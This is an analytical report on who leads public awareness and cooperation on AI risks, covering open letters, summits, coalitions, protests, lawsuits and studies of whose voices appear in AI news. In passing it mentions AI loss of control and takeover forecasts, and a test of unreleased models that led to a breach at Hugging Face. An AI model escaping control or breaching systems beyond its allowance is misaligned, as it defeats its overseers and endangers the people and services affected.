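# Who leads public awareness and cooperation on AI risks, and how participation could broaden

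## The actors, what they do, and how leadership can be judged

Artificial intelligence (AI) already causes harms, such as fraud with cloned voices, and some researchers expect worse, such as systems that escape human control. Those trying to warn about these risks or organise a response include the companies that build the systems, their staff, scientists, think-tanks, campaigners, unions, churches, governments and international bodies. They have very unequal resources and often disagree about which risk deserves attention first. The question of who leads has several answers, because the people who call a meeting are often not the ones who get heard, pay for the work or decide the outcome.

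### From Asilomar to the Paris Call

The early discussions took place among invited experts. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014, gathered researchers and executives at Asilomar in California. CSER (2017), a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, called the meeting a sequel to FLI's 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. The Icelandic research institute IIIM reported 150 attendees, including Elon Musk, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Alphabet's Eric Schmidt.

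The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the Asilomar principles were chosen. Staff distilled a list of principles from published reports and surveyed the guests before they arrived. At the meeting, small groups reworked the list, and a final survey measured support for each version of each principle. The organisers kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants. That is a high threshold, but it measures agreement among people FLI had chosen. FLI's *Asilomar AI Principles* describes its conferences as "invite-only".

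In 2023 researchers and executives warned of AI risks in open letters. That November the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and summits in Seoul, Paris and India followed. In 2025 the United Nations (UN) General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026.

AI risks became a more urgent concern in the summer of 2026. In July, tests of unreleased OpenAI models led to a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By September, world leaders were calling at the UN for a slower AI race. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed those calls on FLI's behalf and asked for practical solutions. The Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety convened by President Emmanuel Macron, followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for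 AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations as its first signatories.

### What "AI risks" covers

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for the governments of the summit series, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. Malicious use includes scams, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliability to loss of control. Systemic risks are effects on society, such as lost jobs and weakened human autonomy. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition drops these to concentrate on risks at the frontier of capability, and refers readers to other assessments, including the UN panel's, for the broader concerns.

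The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from a China-based body, divides the field differently, using five areas and leaving out military AI. It finds that crime, false information and failures of critical systems already do considerable harm, and describes the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks as still poorly understood.

Groups that stress different risks often work apart, partly because of an old disagreement about which risks deserve attention. At Asilomar, the computer scientist Dan Weld signed the principles but objected to one on the limits of future AI. It seemed to him to imply that superhuman AI was close, and he thought this distracted from nearer problems such as job loss and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, replied that in cryptography one plans for the worst case and loses little if it never comes. Weld's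 objection challenges the assumption that little is lost, since worry about distant dangers could use up time and political will that nearer ones need.

The disagreement continued after the conference. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary of interviews by the magazine WIRED, quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who complains that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence. She fears the use of AI models in nuclear operations. Also in the article, a biologist worries about pathogens, a computer scientist about cyberattacks, Yoshua Bengio about the concentration of power, and an economic campaigner about jobs.

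These worries lead to different remedies and different officials. The Paris Call's proposed framework for evaluating models focuses particularly on dangerous misuse and loss of control, so laboratory testers have a clear role in it. A union official worried about layoffs would find little in that clause about her concerns and would do better to go to an employer or a labour ministry.

### The kinds of actor

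Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), develop the most capable general-purpose models. They have access to these models before anyone else and can delay a launch on their own authority. In the survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated, from 1 to 5, how responsible different actors are for addressing each risk. They rated developers of general-purpose AI most responsible, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies a median of 4 or 5 for most risks. These ratings are opinions about who should act and don't show which actors are doing so.

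Employees know what goes on inside a company and can resign in public. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher had resigned publicly, warning that the industry had not internalised the "civilizational stakes" of its race. A resignation gives a warning more weight because the person gives up a job, but they can then no longer see what happens inside the company.

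Academic scientists' standing does not depend on selling a product. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, can take a warning straight to heads of government. In November 2026, he said he would tell a group of government leaders about a forecast by Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, that AI could take control from humans within a few years (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde*, 2026). The forecast is Christiano's personal estimate. In September he had put the chance of catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%, and when he later said it was something like a coin toss, he was assuming that laboratories build as fast as they can.

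Think-tanks draft options for governments, and their staff can write with colleagues in other countries when officials are barely talking. Contributors to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) include Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, Markus Anderljung and Claire Dennis of Britain's Centre for the Governance of AI, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

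Campaign groups can accuse a company by name, which a government negotiating with that company may prefer to avoid. Categories such as "campaign group" describe activities better than organisations. FLI, for example, is included here for its public campaigns, such as Protect What's Human, but it also does policy research and calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think-tank.

Unions can bargain and strike, as the Writers Guild of America did in 2023, when it won contract limits on how film and television studios use AI. Faith bodies speak with moral authority and reach people who don't read policy papers. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV issued the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (Holy See Press Office, 2026), which he had signed on the anniversary of a famous papal letter on labour. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with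 first encyclical* (2026) compared the step to Pope Francis's earlier one on climate change. The Vatican has also convened talks with Silicon Valley executives for nearly a decade, according to *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) from the American bishops' conference (USCCB).

Governments make laws, and several have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements with the developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 under which developers may give the American government up to 30 days of access before release. Although this scheme is voluntary, the government also held up the release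 of Anthropic's Fable 5, which no campaign group or university could have done.

International organisations can include every state in one discussion. The UN did this in Geneva, where all 193 members could take part alongside companies, researchers and civil society (organised groups outside government and business). Six months of consultation beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions. However, the UN cannot compel a developer to do anything.

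### Awareness-raising and cooperation

All this activity is either awareness-raising or cooperation. Awareness-raising aims to make the public or officials know about, or care more about, risks from AI. Hinton's message to government leaders is an example. Cooperation on AI risks is joint action across organisations or countries, such as shared tests, standards, reports or agreements. This includes a testing agreement between an institute and a developer.

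The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, shows that a group can lead on public awareness without being listed in a cooperation effort. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public and raised more than $81 billion, the Center published a statement on the risks the company was taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the Center's own newsletter, counted over 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. The first Paris Call list, from nine days earlier, includes Anthropic and four civil society bodies, but not the Center. The list remained open to new names, and we cannot tell whether the Center declined, missed the first list or was never invited.

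Joint statements can count as public awareness work or as cooperation. When over a thousand people sign a warning, they act together, but their aim is to reach an audience. The Paris Call signatories also undertook to build a common framework for evaluating models and to publish the non-sensitive findings. Such a commitment counts as cooperation even if it also serves as publicity, though it is harder to judge whether the signatories carry it out.

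### Four tests of leadership

"Leading" can mean at least four things, and a different kind of record bears on each.

| Test | Question | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Convening | Who starts an effort? | Founding documents, host lists, the first names on letters |
| Voice | Who is heard? | Counts of people quoted in the news, speaker and attendance lists, experiments on which messages persuade |
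| Funding | Who pays? | Grant records, accounts, donor disclosures |
| Decision | Who settles the outcome? | Mandates and voting rules, comparison of what participants asked for with the final text, later changes in law or company practice |

The International AI Safety Report shows why one test of leadership is not enough. Governments convened it through the mandate they gave at Bletchley Park. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its expert advisers, and companies and civil society groups reviewed drafts, so many people had some say. But the advisers provided only technical feedback. Bengio and the writing team had full discretion over the content, and staff of Britain's AI Security Institute served in the secretariat. None of them decided policy through the report, since it makes no specific recommendations.

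Of the tests of leadership, having a voice is the one most easily mistaken for having the power to decide. Ten companies and four civil society bodies signed the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the text promises shutdown mechanisms, but that the French safety group CeSIA objects that it lacks enforcement power. If CeSIA is right, the signatories gained a platform while the companies kept control of the decisions. Signatures alone can't settle this without a later record of what the companies changed.

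Funding is easier to trace, but its effect is harder to establish. The Brookings Institution, the Washington think-tank that published the account by Tanner and colleagues, discloses Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as unrestricted donors and states that donations do not influence its authors' findings. Determining whether the money affects which subjects are studied or which critics find work would require comparing many organisations.

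### Why some stay out

Three explanations for low engagement recur, and each calls for a different remedy. A group may lack the money, staff or expertise to take part. It may lack access, because nobody invites it or the rules exclude it. Or it may be able to take part but care more about other things. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) attributes obstacles to cooperation between countries to a combination of unequal development, unequal capacity and differing priorities. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't indicate how much each contributes.

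The conference's 2026 assessment offers a start on judging whether countries fall short for lack of means. Its researchers checked public documents from 24 countries against 22 indicators and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Thirteen of the 24 are high-income countries, so at least six rich countries fell short, and poverty cannot be the whole explanation. However, the sample included only three countries from the lower-middle and low income groups, and the researchers warn that failing to find evidence of an arrangement does not prove that it is missing.

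Access has varied widely between meetings. Asilomar was by invitation only. France invited AI executives to a working lunch with the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies in June 2026, and also involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions. Several participants in a Brookings dialogue that July saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for governments of the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) to shape AI governance. If exclusion was the main obstacle, those governments should engage more as such meetings open up.

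The United States is the clearest case of different priorities. It has the means and the invitations to take part, yet it joined the Geneva meeting only at working level, and its representative stressed adoption and economic growth. The UN's consultation before that meeting also suggests that priorities differ more broadly. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. But priorities are hard to separate from a lack of means. A ministry with a handful of AI specialists may put capacity-building first because it lacks the means for anything else, and its priorities could change once it has the staff.

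## Who starts and signs open letters, coalitions and protests

Open letters show who convened them more clearly than most other work on AI risks does, because they are published with a date and a list of names. Across eight joint statements published between March 2023 and November 2026, the same few organisers recur, but the signatories change. In 2023 the best-known signatories were computer scientists and technology executives. By 2026 the lists also included a teachers' union, evangelical leaders, a Nigerian press-freedom group and at least one prominent advocate of building AI faster.

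### Two letters in 2023

On 22 March 2023 FLI asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, report that FLI had personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures in the preceding weeks, so their names were already on the letter when it came out. Tens of thousands of people signed afterwards. Struckman and Kupiec gave a count of over 50,000 in less than two months, while the Pakistani newspaper Dawn gave more than 30,000 in March 2026. Because the later figure is lower, the two may count different things (all submissions and checked names, for instance), and neither is a safe measure of support.

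Elon Musk signed the pause letter and later founded his own AI company, xAI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not sign, and complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause. Two months later he signed a 22-word statement, published by the Center for AI Safety on 30 May, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it too. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories that day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* explains that staff verified each one by email or personal contact. A second article in Fortune (2023) noted that many leading players who had not signed the pause letter signed this statement.

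The two demands probably explain much of the difference. A six-month pause would have stopped work at Altman's company, while calling for reducing the risk of extinction to be a global priority didn't commit him to any specific action.

### From a pause to a prohibition

The organisers of the next wave, in the autumn of 2025, asked for more. In September the French safety group CeSIA, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* counted ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state among more than 200 signatories. According to Fast Company (2025), staff from the frontier companies also signed, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech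 Zaremba and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

More than 70 organisations backed the call, but eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* notes that many of them work specifically on AI safety. The former presidents and ministers who signed came from a wider range of places, including Colombia, Argentina and Taiwan. The article adds that the organisers suggested routes to a treaty but did not demand a particular next step.

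A month later, on 22 October 2025, FLI went further than it had in 2023. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing AI that surpasses human intelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 signatories that day. Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed, as they had in 2023. So did Prince Harry and Meghan, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Pope on AI. Futurism's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon* noted that Altman, Amodei and Musk did not sign.

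FLI's Anthony Aguirre told People Matters that he wanted the statement to give people "social permission" to talk about the subject. Signatories ranging from a duke to a talk-radio host suit that aim better than a list of machine-learning professors would, because people of very different politics can find someone they recognise. The list is less useful to an official who wants to know how to write the ban.

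### How FLI built the Pro-Human declaration

For its next project, FLI sought organisations with members of their own. According to Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, FLI's press release of 4 March 2026, participants wrote the Pro-Human AI Declaration over several in-person workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it. They settled on 33 principles under five themes (Dawn counted 34). The principles include denying AI legal personhood, requiring labels that tell people whether they are dealing with a bot, and making executives criminally liable if they are responsible for certain egregious harms.

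FLI had used a similar method at Asilomar nine years earlier, with very different guests. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) displays the logos of 42 organisations, none of them a frontier AI company. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (America's main union federation), the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association. The Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies both endorsed it, as did Bannon, Ralph Nader and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser.

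The absence of those companies affected the content. Executives had little reason to endorse a text that threatens some of them with prosecution, and that principle probably would not have passed at Asilomar, where company heads were among the guests. Unions and churches got principles on jobs, children and family life into a text that might otherwise have focused on loss of control.

Even so, FLI remained the convener. It issued the press release, its co-founder Max Tegmark helped coordinate the project, and Aguirre spoke for it. During the same weeks, FLI ran its own advertising campaign on the theme. FLI is also involved in the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a standing body of more than 50 groups on four continents, which Aguirre co-founded with four others. The coalition's steering committee consists of FLI, the Montreal research institute Mila, the philanthropic organisation Omidyar, Project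 Liberty and a firm called Ergo Impact, with no union or faith body. This suggests that the newcomers have gained a voice, but that a think-tank, a research institute and their wealthy allies still start the initiatives.

### Employees, rights groups and critics of Anthropic

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, some of them senior executives, published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. This conditional request is far milder than FLI's proposed ban, but a slowdown would affect the signatories' own work. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covered the letter together with another from the same period, in which people worried about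 too much control over AI defended the importance of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Civil society groups went much further on 29 September. More than 60 organisations and experts, by the count in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*, demanded an immediate worldwide halt to the development, deployment and sale of frontier AI. They also asked investors to suspend financing. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the text. The Nigerian group signed alongside other members of IFEX, a network for freedom of expression. The signatories would lift the halt only after five conditions:

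- independent assessors certify models before release, including their containment and shutdown mechanisms;
- companies disclose what they spend on safety, along with serious incidents and failed tests;
- companies carry out human rights and environmental checks, with civil and criminal liability behind them;
- governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control;
- strict controls apply in critical sectors such as health and finance.

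These groups work on issues including labour rights, racial justice, education and the environment, and they put existential risk in the same paragraph as fraud, surveillance and lost entry-level jobs. A moratorium serves both sides of the long-standing disagreement over which risks should take priority, though the two sides could still disagree over which condition to give up first in a negotiation.

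That summer, before the UN meeting in Geneva, the child-rights charity 5Rights Foundation gathered support from more than 50 organisations and experts for ten measures to make AI safe for children, Save the Children reported.

On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety released the MisAnthropic Statement, which is unusual because it names a single company, Anthropic. At least 80 prominent people had signed it at launch, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for rules that suit it. They call on people to reject the company's attempt to gain power in the name of the greater good.

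Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* lists the signatories of an open letter objecting to Anthropic, including the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, an economist, and Sheldon Glashow, a physicist, as well as Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) adds Guillaume Verdon, a leading voice of accelerationism, the movement for developing AI as fast as possible. Verdon and Tegmark almost certainly want different things to happen next, though both object to Anthropic. Some signatories come from companies with a commercial interest in how the public sees Anthropic. Exame also sensibly notes that the letter attacks the company's conduct and is not a technical test of its models.

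| Statement | Date | Issued by | Demand | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | FLI | Six-month pause in training the most powerful models | Over 30,000 or over 50,000, depending on the count |
| Extinction statement | May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Make extinction risk a global priority | Over 300 at launch, including heads of frontier companies |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | September 2025 | CeSIA, The Future Society, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI | International limits by the end of 2026 | Over 200 people and 70 organisations |
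| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | FLI | Ban until there is scientific consensus and public support | Over 800 at launch: scientists, celebrities, broadcasters |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | March 2026 | FLI and coalition partners | 33 principles | Unions, faith groups, left and right |
| Pacing the Frontier | July 2026 | Employees of frontier companies | Government help with tools for a slowdown | Over 1,200 employees |
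| Moratorium call | September 2026 | Civil society groups | Global halt until five conditions hold | Over 60 organisations and experts |
| MisAnthropic Statement | November 2026 | Center for AI Safety | Reject Anthropic's bid for power | At least 80 at launch, over 1,000 within a week |

FLI and the Center for AI Safety issued five of the eight best-known statements. That is a large share for two groups, given that teachers, bishops and climate activists now take an interest in the subject, although a list of lesser-known statements might look different. National leaders have used the format too. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched a call for control of frontier AI models, which 22 leaders endorsed, including those of Kenya and South Africa. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United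 States, China, Britain and France were missing. France convened its own Paris Call seven weeks later.

### Company leaders as warners

A chief executive can get attention without collecting signatures. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, thought his colleagues understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Fortune, 2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the outcry with an essay urging AI companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to coordinate a slowdown.

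Altman and Musk publicly supported him, according to The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*. Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta kept his distance, President Trump called the threat "a HOAX", and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, used the proposal to argue for global coordination. Few campaign groups could make themselves heard this widely in less than a week.

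Critics say that such warnings serve the firms. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies were trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight just before midterm elections and share sales (*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that talk of unproven threats draws attention away from surveillance and from military AI that already helps to kill people. Amnesty International (2023) had objected to the extinction statement on similar grounds, arguing that the executives giving the warning were building the technology and already had the power to make it less harmful.

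In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, also questioned the executives' motives. He accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering, meaning that Clark was scaring officials into rules that favour his company. Sacks and Amnesty agree about the self-interest but disagree about the risk, since Amnesty thinks the executives do too little about real harms and Sacks thinks they invent dangers.

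The reply is that insiders know most, since outsiders see the internal evidence only by invitation. Anthropic did invite METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review its data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so in this case an outside body supported the claim that things are speeding up. On motive, Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Amodei told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, that people can already check some of his claims and that others depend on the future.

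But the charge can still hold even if the concern is sincere. Albergotti also quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried and finds the company hypocritical for that very reason. Consequential actions may be better evidence than tone of voice, and each side can cite some. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, describes an exchange in which Amodei pointed to a delayed model, a clash with the American defence department and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. His critic Nathan Calvin pointed to $500 billion in computing deals, an abandoned commitment to slow down alone if necessary, and a draft bill that would override parts of state law.

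On 30 November, eleven days after the share sale, Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. He called this substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The announcement came too late to win over investors in that sale, but the shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so it isn't obvious that the delay cost the owners anything. Amodei still describes a full stop as infeasible and undesirable.

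The insiders' knowledge is a good reason to listen to them about what their models can do, but a much weaker reason to let them draft the rules, since a parent, a union or a regulator may know more about how the models harm people.

### Marches, churches and a lawsuit

In February 2026 more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta. They wanted the heads of the leading companies to publicly support a pause. In November the campaign group Pause AI UK led hundreds through the city and also asked for tighter regulation. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak quoted three of the November marchers, aged 24, 33 and 60, and all three spoke of human extinction. Three interviews are too few to describe a crowd reliably, and "hundreds" is too vague to tell whether the movement had grown since February.

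On 9 November, members of Climate Defenders, New York Communities for Change and Planet Over Profit gathered at Anthropic's Manhattan offices to oppose the share sale. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that police arrested five people who had blocked an employee entrance, and that the protesters feared soaring valuations could end in a wider economic crash. Their protest was therefore not simply about AI safety.

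Unions in this record mainly sign texts written by others, while the Vatican also hosts events. Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah had a speaking role at the launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical, according to Business Today's *Anthropic eyes historic listing*. In July 2026, Nobel laureates meeting at the Vatican's Borgo Laudato Si' adopted a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). The Church can therefore bring company founders and disarmament campaigners to its own events, which would be harder for an American teachers' union. Giving a company a platform is also risky because it can look like an endorsement.

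On 12 November, four advocacy groups took the more forceful step of suing AI companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI arm of Musk's SpaceX, from developing or deploying new models. They rely on California's unfair competition law. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. The groups also say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms.

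The press release in the Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* shows that the plaintiffs have different reasons for suing. Heat Initiative's chief executive talks about chatbots that push children towards suicide, and fears that the protections her group has fought for won't be enough against systems nobody controls. The founder of the Irreplaceable Education Fund talks about jobs, schools and energy bills. Three of the four plaintiffs, all except the Fund, had endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration eight months earlier. This suggests that some endorsers were ready to do more than add their names, though it doesn't prove that the New Orleans meeting led to the lawsuit.

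The plaintiffs also used the executives' own warnings against them. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* lists the remarks the plaintiffs cite, including Altman's 2015 statement that AI would probably lead to the end of the world and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes. Even if those warnings were only marketing, they now help opponents argue that the companies knew the danger.

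Unlike an open letter, a lawsuit could lead a judge to order a company to stop, but the plaintiffs must first persuade the court that a law on business practices covers the company's conduct. State governments are trying similar arguments. Florida sued OpenAI in June and in September asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending when the four groups filed their suit, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight more states sued in October.

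### What a signature leaves out

A long list of names does not necessarily show agreement. Struckman and Kupiec, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

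Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Of two computer scientists who signed, Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Another person hadn't read the whole letter. The signatories put their names to it to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Their own worries included misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power.

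This was a course paper without peer review, and only about a quarter of the people emailed took part. The sample was very small and biased by the paper's own account, so it is weak evidence about the tens of thousands who signed later. It does show, though, that respected experts will sign a text they largely reject. This problem is probably worse for a declaration with 33 principles than for a 22-word sentence, although some of the declaration's endorsers had helped to write it.

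Signature lists also don't show how much effort each person put in. Tegmark, who helped coordinate the Pro-Human project, gets one line, and so does a celebrity who answered one email. Marchers and plaintiffs give up a day or months of their time, and the people arrested in Manhattan risked more than that, but a count of signatures includes none of this.

A letter's influence is even harder to judge from a list of signatories. Futurism concluded that the pause letter did practically nothing, since OpenAI went on to release GPT-5. That is fair if the aim was a pause, but the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed mostly wanted attention, and they got it. The press debated the letter for weeks, and governments met at Bletchley Park that November. However, ChatGPT's popularity was alarming officials at the same time, and nobody has separated the two effects. One interviewee, Peter Reiner, believed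 the letter gave companies cover to be more cautious, but admitted it was impossible to know how fast they would have gone without it. The Red Lines campaign will be easier to judge than most, because its organisers set governments a deadline of the end of 2026.

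## Whose warnings reach the public through the news

Most people who hear about an open letter or a march hear about it from journalists, who decide what to report and whom to quote. Researchers have been measuring these choices since at least 2018. They found that British and American news quoted people from companies far more often than any other group, although recent coverage is often more sceptical than this suggests.

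### How researchers count voices

Researchers use content analysis to study whose warnings about AI appear in the news. They choose a set of outlets and a period, search for articles containing terms such as "artificial intelligence", and usually discard those that mention AI only in passing. They then code the articles, which means recording the same kinds of facts about each one, such as who speaks in it and which risks it describes. When two people code the same articles separately, their rate of agreement shows how much the results depend on who does the coding.

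Whose warnings a study finds in the news can depend heavily on which articles it samples. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, searched a database of online news for 40 AI-related terms and got 921,057 links from six countries. They kept 178,172 from recognised news sites but could download only 31,252 articles, because the rest had disappeared or required a subscription or sign-up. Of the downloaded articles, 12,385 described some harm from AI. Newspapers that charge readers are therefore likely to be missing or underrepresented, however influential they are.

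The share of quoted sources who work in industry measures how often reporters turned to them, and so their chance to be heard, but not how much space they got or whether readers believed them. Industry sources may not be reassuring, since Dario Amodei counts as one when he warns that AI is dangerous. No share is obviously correct either, because a story about a product launch will naturally quote the company launching it.

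### Company voices

The best-known count of AI news coverage dates from 2018, about four years before ChatGPT. A team at the Reuters Institute, an Oxford centre for the study of journalism, analysed eight months of coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, and that 33% of the unique sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen complained that coverage treated AI mainly as a private commercial concern and often amplified self-interested claims about its value.

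Many of the academics in the news about AI also worked for the companies. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often 114 news outlets had mentioned the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, up to September 2019. Ten people in each country received at least 70% of the mentions, while more than half of the scholars received none. Scholars with industry ties made up 16% of the sample and received 64.8% of the mentions, but only 18.3% of the academic citations. The study found no significant relationship between how often other academics cited a scholar and how often the news mentioned them.

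Companies have large press offices that can get their scientists into the news, but they also hire scientists who are already famous, so it isn't clear whether the job leads to the coverage or the other way around. Interviews with British technology journalists suggest that habit also plays a part. Reporters short of time go back to people who speak well and answer quickly, and some admitted to reusing quotes from other outlets' articles, so one appearance tends to lead to more. One journalist estimated getting at least one email a day that mentioned AI, and a small charity has to compete with all of those for attention.

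The *New York Times* relied on industry even more heavily in early 2024. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of the newspaper's AI articles from January to March worked for commercial technology organisations. The full report, *Selective Perspectives*, puts civil society at 6% of those quoted. Barakat also found that reporters typically described people from industry as "experts" but a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert", and tended to present people from universities and non-profits as sceptics whatever they had said.

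Barakat examined one newspaper over three months, and she works for a public interest firm that wants the press to quote a wider range of people. Her reading of the labels depends on which examples she chose. Her count is harder to dismiss, but comparing it with the British 33% doesn't show that industry's share doubled, because the countries, outlets and methods all differ.

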